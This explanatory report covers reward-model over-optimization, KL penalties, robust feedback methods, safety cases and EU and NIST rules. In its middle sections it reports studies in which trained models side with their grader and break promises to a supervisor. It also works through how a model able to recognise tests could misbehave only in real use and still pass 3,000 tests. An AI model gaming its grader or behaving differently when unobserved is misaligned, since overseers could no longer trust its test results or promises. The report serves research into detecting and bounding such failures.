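Developers often train a language model to write answers that get high scores from a reward model. The reward model is a network that learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of answers. On a random sample of answers, its errors may look like harmless noise, with scores too high about as often as too low. But an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so training that raises the score also tends to find overrated answers.

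### The best of 1,000 answers

The simplest way to optimize against a score is best-of-n, which generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose an answer's true quality V and the reward model's error X are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is V + X, with a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve is 3.24 on average, so the winning score averages 3.24 × √2, or 4.58. Because quality and error vary equally, each contributes half of this on average. The winner's true quality therefore averages 2.29, and the reward model overrates it by the same average amount, even though the model's error averages zero over all answers.

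The outcome is very different if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Errors drawn from Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom are typically similar in size to bell-curve errors. Half of them are smaller than 0.82 in size, compared with 0.67 for the bell curve. But about one answer in 200 gets a score more than 10 points too high. With 1,000 answers, the winning score is typically around 27, and nearly all of it is error.

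| Answers to choose from | Winner's average quality, bell-curve errors | Winner's average quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.04 |

A developer who tried only ten answers would conclude that the score works well. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that when quality has an upper limit, it keeps improving as more answers are tried if the score's errors follow a bell curve, levels off if the errors have exponential tails, and falls back to the average if the tails are heavier.

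Even bell-curve errors can do harm if they are larger for wrong answers. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. Scores for right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and scores for wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A random right answer outscores a random wrong one 67% of the time, so the score looks useful, but 94% of the answers that score above 4 are wrong. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes best-of-n as this kind of competition between the upper tails of the scores for right and wrong answers.

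Such a fault barely changes the results of ordinary tests. If the reward model's highest-scoring 0.1% of answers are all wrong instead of all right, average accuracy over sampled answers falls by 0.1 percentage points. The accuracy of best-of-1,000 sampling falls by 63 points, because at least one of 1,000 answers is in the top 0.1% about 63% of the time.

### Whether a KL penalty limits the damage

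Developers usually also train the model's parameters with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. To keep the model from drifting towards strange answers, they often subtract a penalty from the reward, in proportion to the KL divergence

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) and P(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after training. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed.

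*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. If the original model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any M and any ε above zero, some model has an average score above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε. If true quality is light-tailed and ε is small, that model's average quality is almost the same as the original's.

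Suppose the chance of a score above u is 1/(2u²) for large u, as with the errors in the table. A score above 1,000 then occurs once in two million answers. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by about 20, with a KL divergence of 0.089. If it instead gives answers that score above a million once in 100,000 times, it gains about the same amount with a divergence of only 0.00016. If quality follows a standard bell curve, a divergence of D can raise average quality by at most √(2D), which is 0.42 in the first case and 0.018 in the second.

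The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets average quality grow without limit.

The guarantee's weak point is its assumption that the reward model's errors are independent of answer quality. Kwa and colleagues use an example to show that light tails alone are not enough. Suppose the reward model makes no errors on very good or very bad answers, but has bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers within one point of average quality. The highest scores then go almost entirely to answers in that middle range. As selection for high scores gets stronger, the quality of the selected answers levels off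 at one point above average instead of growing without limit.

### Measurements of over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the "true" scores. They then trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As they optimized against these smaller models, the true score rose at first and then fell.

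With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the formulas that fitted best were

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 2.4 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to n = 60,000.

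Larger reward models and more data helped, but a KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping the training early. Bell-curve errors that were independent of the answers could not have made the true score fall, so the errors must have had heavier tails or depended on the answers. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

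Those experiments used GPT-3 models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. It shows in theory that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. In its experiments, which used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the gain closely followed the predicted dependence on M. If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

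Serious failures do not always occur. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. The program that Starling-7B scored highest out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than one picked at random. A Starling model was also one of the two whose scores had looked mostly light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. Because Gui and colleagues used only 32 answers per question, we can't tell from their results what would happen with 1,000.

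### Models that side with their grader

Besides learning which particular answers are overrated, a model may learn the more general skill of working out what its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour whether it is following the grader or the developers' intentions.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to separate them. The team trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. For the other, the documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not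 to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it.

The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

| Stage of training | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version depended far more on the grader's supposed preference. The tendency to follow the grader also rose on average in choices between equally good coding styles, though the increase was weak or uncertain on some tasks. In a separate test, Højmark and colleagues used a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned in training to cheat on unit tests. Reversing the grader's supposed preference shifted this model's coding style choices by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

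The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the invented documents may also have changed more than the model's picture of its grader. But if the result holds more widely, a good score from a grader is weak evidence of how such a model behaves when the grader is absent or wrong.

### What robust methods for human feedback cover

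Several researchers have applied robust statistics to the human choices from which reward models learn. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) assumes that a person prefers answer a to answer b in comparison i with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b) + δᵢ))),

where r is the true reward and δᵢ is the corruption, which is zero for most comparisons. If a is better by 2 points, people choose it 88% of the time. A corruption of −6 reduces this to 2%. The non-zero values may come from careless people or from people who want to mislead the reward model, so the method does consider deliberate attack.

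But the corruption budget counts bad comparisons in the training data. In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, every label matched the judge's preference, so the corruption rate ε was zero, yet over-optimization still occurred. A perfect filter for bad labels would have left the data unchanged, and training could have produced the same reward model. The harmful errors were in the reward model's scores for answers that nobody had compared.

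A bound on the average size of the reward model's error gives only a weak bound for best-of-n. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely as before, so the average error on the answers it chooses is at most n times the original average. If the original average is 0.01 and n is 1,000, the bound is 10, which is useless when quality has a standard deviation of 1. Reinforcement learning has no such limit on how much more likely an answer can become.

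Some guarantees extend to the optimized model. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and others for a cautious method, which gives low scores to answers whose quality is uncertain from the data. The method works if the comparisons sufficiently cover the relevant answers. Anyone relying on such a guarantee has to check that coverage for the answers the model gives after training.

Random label errors also matter. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which 25% label noise made best-of-n worse once n exceeded 16. Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, and the gain still grew with the amount of data in much the same way. The two results are compatible because they recorded the gain at the best n for each reward model, while the earlier experiment shows what happens when n exceeds that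 value.

A more direct remedy is to collect new labels on the trained model's current answers. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments, using each model as its own grader. A stronger Claude model was the expert. Within a few hundred steps, the expert's scores were falling while the grader's kept rising. Even when stopped at the best point, training achieved only 8% (Qwen) and 39% (Haiku) of the improvement possible with the expert's own scores. Regularly retraining the graders on fresh expert feedback achieved about 80% of that improvement for Qwen and all of it for Haiku, with up to 20 and 10 times fewer expert judgments, respectively, than training directly on the expert's scores.

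### When a model can recognise a test

Training can also undermine the sampling bound, under which 3,000 random trials without a failure imply a failure rate below about 0.1%. The bound assumes that the trials come from the same distribution as real inputs. That assumption is false if a model can tell tests from real use and behaves better in tests. Signs of real use then work like a backdoor trigger, although no attacker planted one.

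*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use by asking them questions about where 746 transcripts came from. It reports the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

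A model that distinguishes tests from real inputs with an AUROC of 0.89 is often wrong, but it could still defeat a test by misbehaving only on inputs it rates as almost certainly real. Suppose its ratings of tests and real inputs follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.89 puts their centres 1.73 standard deviations apart. If the model misbehaves only above a threshold that one test in 10,000 crosses, it has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. About 2.4% of real inputs cross the same threshold, so it fails 24 times as often in real use as the bound would allow.

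This calculation shows what the measured ability would make possible, not that any model behaves this way. Li and colleagues measured recognition only when models were asked, and expressly did not measure whether models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts and real ones produced distinguishable internal activity in all six models it examined, but that doesn't show that the difference affects their behaviour.

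The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to recognising a test changed how often the model complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that stating that they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do.

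Such statements are also rare. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), they appeared in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition for 11 of 15 models. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats its own very low count as a lower bound. Finding no mention of a test in the written reasoning therefore does not restore the sampling assumption.

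One way to come closer to it is to build tests from real use. Li and colleagues describe a method that takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the model under test write a new one. The earlier replies may still come from a different model, and Li and colleagues found that the style of those replies affects how real a conversation looks. The method also supplies few examples of situations that are rare in real conversations, such as a chance to disable a monitoring system, so developers still have to invent tests for them.

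## Writing a safety claim that the guarantee supports

A safety claim that a guarantee can support has five parts: the property the system keeps, the corruption under which it keeps that property, the knowledge and corruption budget of whoever chooses the corruption, the assumptions, and the level of confidence. A claim such as "Our system is robust to attack" is too vague to check because it doesn't specify these parts.

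### Three claims in full

Suppose a chemical plant uses the median of 101 temperature sensors. Its operator could claim:

> The median stays within 1°C of the true temperature even if an attacker who sees every reading replaces any 44 of them, provided that at least 95 of the 101 sensors would otherwise read within 1°C of the truth.

At least 51 readings have to stay on the right side of each limit, so with 95 accurate readings the median can withstand 95 − 51 = 44 replacements. The breakdown point alone would suggest 50. The arithmetic is certain, so the operator's confidence depends on whether at least 95 sensors are accurate. If each has an independent 2% chance of being more than 1°C off, at least 95 will be accurate 99.6% of the time. But if 30 of them hang on a wall that heats up in the afternoon sun, their errors are not independent. On a sunny day only 71 may be accurate, in which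 case the median can withstand only 20 replacements.

The next claim is about an image classifier with randomized smoothing. The classifier gave the same answer for 99,000 of 100,000 copies of an image with added noise (σ = 0.5).

> With 99.9% confidence, no change of length less than 1.15 to this image alters the majority answer, even if the attacker knows the model and the amount of noise. This requires the system to vote using fresh noise for every input.

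The 0.1% chance of error applies to each image separately, so a developer who certifies 1,000 images should allow for about one false certificate. To be 99% confident that all 1,000 certificates are right, the developer can lower the chance of error to 0.001% per image, which reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.68σ.

In the invented language model test, four testers with the source code got the model to do four of 50 forbidden tasks within ten attempts each.

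> With 95% confidence, attackers who are as skilled as these testers, know the safeguards and get ten attempts at each task break at most about 17% of tasks like these. This assumes that the limit on attempts holds and that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use.

The testers broke only four of the tasks (8%), but if the true rate were 17%, they would still have broken four or fewer about one time in 20. The 95% confidence level accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for better attackers, and no statistical formula can estimate how much better they might be.

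### What each kind of guarantee supports

| Guarantee | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support | Evidence that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown point | The estimate's error stays finite below this corruption rate | The estimate is accurate, or a model trained on the data is safe | The maximum bias at the expected corruption rate, and checks on the clean data |
| Poisoning certificate | This prediction stays the same under any change to the training data within the budget | The prediction is correct, or predictions on other inputs are safe | Accuracy on clean data, a certificate for each input in use, and records of who supplied the data |
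| Noise benchmark | Errors are rare under the kinds and amounts of noise tested | Deliberate changes of the same size are harmless | A smoothing certificate or a defence-aware test |
| Smoothing certificate | This answer stays the same within the certified radius | The answer is correct, or survives larger changes or changes of another kind | Accuracy on clean inputs, a reason why attackers can't exceed the radius, and attacks beyond it |
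| Defence-aware test | Testers with this skill, knowledge and effort succeeded at this rate | No successful attack exists, or stronger attackers would fail | Stronger testers, enforced limits on attempts, monitoring in use, and certificates where possible |

### When an average is enough

A bound on average error is enough when each harm is small and reversible, and the total harm is the sum of the individual harms. If a spam filter misfiles 1% of 10,000 messages and each mistake wastes ten seconds of somebody's time, the total loss is about 17 minutes, and it hardly matters which 100 messages the filter gets wrong.

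The bound may still have to cover an attacker. If spammers can add to the training data, measuring this spam filter's average error under random label flips is not enough. Steinhardt and colleagues' bound for filtered training data is the right kind of guarantee here because it limits the average error under the worst poisoning within a budget. The developer also has to check that the harms are small. If all 100 misfiled messages are job offers to the same person, that person is seriously harmed even though the average error is low.

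Suppose a model controls a valve that can release toxic gas, and makes ten million decisions a year. An error rate of one in a million would mean ten releases a year. To keep the chance of even one release below about 1% a year, the rate has to be below one in a billion. Showing this by random testing would take about three billion trials without a failure, and the result would still not cover inputs that an attacker chooses.

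When a single failure is irreversible, the developer needs a worst-case bound, which can come from outside the model. For example, a mechanical lock limits the damage, whatever the model outputs, by keeping a valve shut above a certain pressure. This works as long as the attacker can't reach the lock or falsify its pressure reading.

### Guarantees in a safety case

Developers can combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, quotes a UK defence standard that requires the argument to be convincing, understandable and valid, and to address one particular use of the system in one particular setting. The setting matters because changing it can give attackers new powers.

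One kind of safety case is an argument that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses a method called Assurance 2.0 to determine how much confidence such an argument about cyberattacks deserves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also describes control cases, which rely on measures that developers put around the model.

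An inability argument needs no corruption budget, because if a model can't do something, no prompt will make it. But this claim covers every possible prompt, so a low score on an ordinary test is weak evidence for it. Testers have to try hard to bring out the ability, just as they would to break a defence.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a case where inability is not available. Their hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer wants to show that the expected harm it adds stays below a threshold T. The argument runs as follows:

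1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need.
2. A red team tries to get the requests answered, and the developer records how many each member gets through in a given time.
3. The developer adds the time that an attacker would lose to account bans.
4. An "uplift model" combines this with estimates of how long attackers will persist and how likely they are to succeed after a given time.
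5. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

Suppose 100 people a year each spend three months on an attempt. Without the assistant, 0.1% succeed, and with an unprotected assistant, 1% do. With safeguards, they spend two of the three months looking for ways around the safeguards, and 0.2% succeed. The unprotected assistant would add 0.9 expected successes a year, while the protected one adds 0.1. If one success does $1 billion of damage, the protected assistant's added risk is $100 million a year, which the developer compares with T.

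The claim is about an average, but the evidence for it comes from people searching for the most harmful inputs. The developer averages over attackers rather than random prompts. This is a reasonable way to handle rare disasters if one accepts a small probability of disaster. No estimate of the average will satisfy someone who doesn't, since an expected 0.1 successful attacks a year still means about one every ten years.

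The argument covers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A separate claim has to establish that the assistant poses no other risk of the same class, including through experts or better-funded groups. That claim may be harder to support than the one about novices.

The developer also has to respond in time. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer can correct a growing risk within a month, which they call an arbitrary stand-in. Suppose a universal jailbreak, a simple method that works on any request, is published and the safeguards stop working overnight. If successes are spread evenly over the year, a month without protection adds 0.9/12, or 0.075, expected successes, and six months adds 0.45.

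Certificates could support parts of this case. The example developer retrains the safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, including those that people report online or submit for a reward. An attacker could submit false reports to poison the training data. A poisoning certificate could show that a classifier's answer to a particular request would stay the same despite up to a stated number of false reports. A noise benchmark could support the narrower claim that ordinary typing errors rarely get a harmful request past the classifier.

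Some safety cases concern a model that might itself work against its developers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies methods from established safety-critical industries to a case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and about deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers don't share. Such cases can't assume that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use, because that is part of what they have to prove. Clymer and colleagues state the same condition as a separate claim in their misuse case, so a reviewer can ask for evidence of it.

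### How the rules draw the line

The European Union's AI Act separates accidents from attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers study unintended changes in a model's outputs from both adversarial and non-adversarial causes under the name of robustness. The Act uses two words. The European Commission's *Article 15* page has the text, which applies to high-risk AI systems:

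- Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires them to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. It suggests backups and other redundancy, and requires developers of systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs.
- Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It names data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

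A noise benchmark is therefore evidence for paragraph 4, while certificates and defence-aware tests are relevant to paragraph 5. A safeguard can satisfy one paragraph without satisfying the other. For example, having three identical copies of a model vote on each answer can correct a random hardware fault in one copy, but an adversarial example causes the same error in all three.

Some problems don't fit neatly under either paragraph. An employee with permission to edit the training data may not count as an unauthorised third party, and there is no third party when a model learns to exploit a flawed reward. A developer should write separate claims for these cases, whichever paragraph a regulator would put them under.

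Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some biometric systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

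Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Once the EU has published the reference for a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only a standard on quality management was out.

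The European Commission asked for separate specifications on robustness and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, includes that draft in its list of major European drafts, but no draft on the list has "robustness" in its title.

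The cybersecurity draft has sections on poisoning tests, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-team tests and acceptance criteria, so a developer who follows it would have to document much of what the five-part claim needs. The draft explicitly offers no "guarantees against all possible attacks". It also lets a provider use other measures it can justify when a technique is not reasonably attainable. A presumption of legal compliance would therefore not prove that any particular attack fails.

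The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, AI 100-2, as voluntary guidance. The taxonomy separates predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones, such as chatbots. For both, it distinguishes attacks that make the system unavailable, corrupt its outputs or expose private information. For generative systems it adds misuse, where somebody gets around the restrictions on what the system will produce. Developers can use these categories to state which property a safety claim covers.

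The taxonomy leaves out failures that happen without an attacker, so it can't be used to show that a system copes with accidents. It also contains no recommendation on how much risk to tolerate, because that depends on the application.

When NIST announced an earlier edition, it also warned that developers have "no foolproof defense" against attacks that make AI systems malfunction. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* summarises the reasons. Formal verification, which proves properties of a system mathematically, is expensive for machine learning. Defences lack reliable benchmarks, and testing new ones against attack is slow and difficult, so evaluations are less rigorous.

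### Justifying the corruption budget

Neither Article 15 nor the NIST taxonomy gives a developer a number to use as the corruption budget, and mathematics can't supply one either. A certificate proves only that an attack within the budget will fail. The probability of failure is at most

P(attacker exceeds the budget) + P(an assumption is false) + P(the certificate is wrong).

Suppose these are 5%, 2% and 0.1%, which add up to 7.1%. Making the certificate a hundred times more reliable would reduce the total only to about 7.0%, while halving the chance that an attacker exceeds the budget would reduce it to 4.6%. In this case, better access controls would reduce the risk more than a better proof would.

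The budget should be stated in units that the attacker has to acquire. In the chemical plant, suppose the 101 sensors send their readings through ten network gateways, nine with ten sensors and one with 11. An attacker who takes over four gateways controls at most 41 sensors, which is within the budget of 44, but one who takes over five controls at least 50. The operator can therefore claim protection against an attacker who controls any four gateways, and can check who has access to each. But if all the sensors accept software updates signed with the same key, an attacker who steals that key controls all 101.

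The same question applies to training data. If a model learns from everything on the web, a budget below 250 documents is not credible, because anyone can publish 250 pages. If it learns only from known publishers who sign their articles, an attacker has to compromise a publisher or become one. That is harder, but one compromised publisher can supply thousands of false articles.

The developer can allow for this by changing how a partition vote divides the data. Levine and Feizi's method assigns each item to a model by a hash of the item, so 1,000 false articles would reach about 245 of 250 models. If the developer instead hashes the publisher's name, all of a publisher's articles go to the same model, and compromising that publisher changes at most one vote. With 150 votes for the winner and 60 for the runner-up, the answer stays the same if any 44 publishers are compromised, however many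 articles each supplies. However, large publishers make the parts uneven, so some models may have too little data to be accurate.

The guarantee now depends on how hard it is to become a publisher. If registering a convincing publisher costs $100, the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who has just under $30,000, can afford almost 300, far more than 44. If identity checks raise the price to $1,000, the novice can afford fewer than 30. Records of where data came from, known as data provenance, make it possible to count publishers, but a valid signature only identifies who supplied an article and doesn't show that its contents are trustworthy.

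Limits on attempts also need enforcement. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring how much account bans hinder attackers by having a separate team try to get around identity checks. During the main test, the developer tells the red team when a ban would have happened and adds time to their score instead of banning them. If a new account takes three days to obtain and an attacker triggers 20 bans before succeeding, the bans add 60 days. If stolen accounts are on sale for instant use, the bans add almost no time.

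Distance budgets are the hardest to justify in this way. Someone allowed to change one pixel slightly can usually replace the whole image, so access controls rarely keep changes small. The limit may come from a physical constraint, such as how large a sticker on a road sign can be before someone notices it, or from a person who compares the image with the original. The insurer that receives scans from claimants has neither kind of limit if it never sees the patient or the original scan. Getting the scans directly from the hospital, signed by the scanner, would protect it better than certifying a larger radius.
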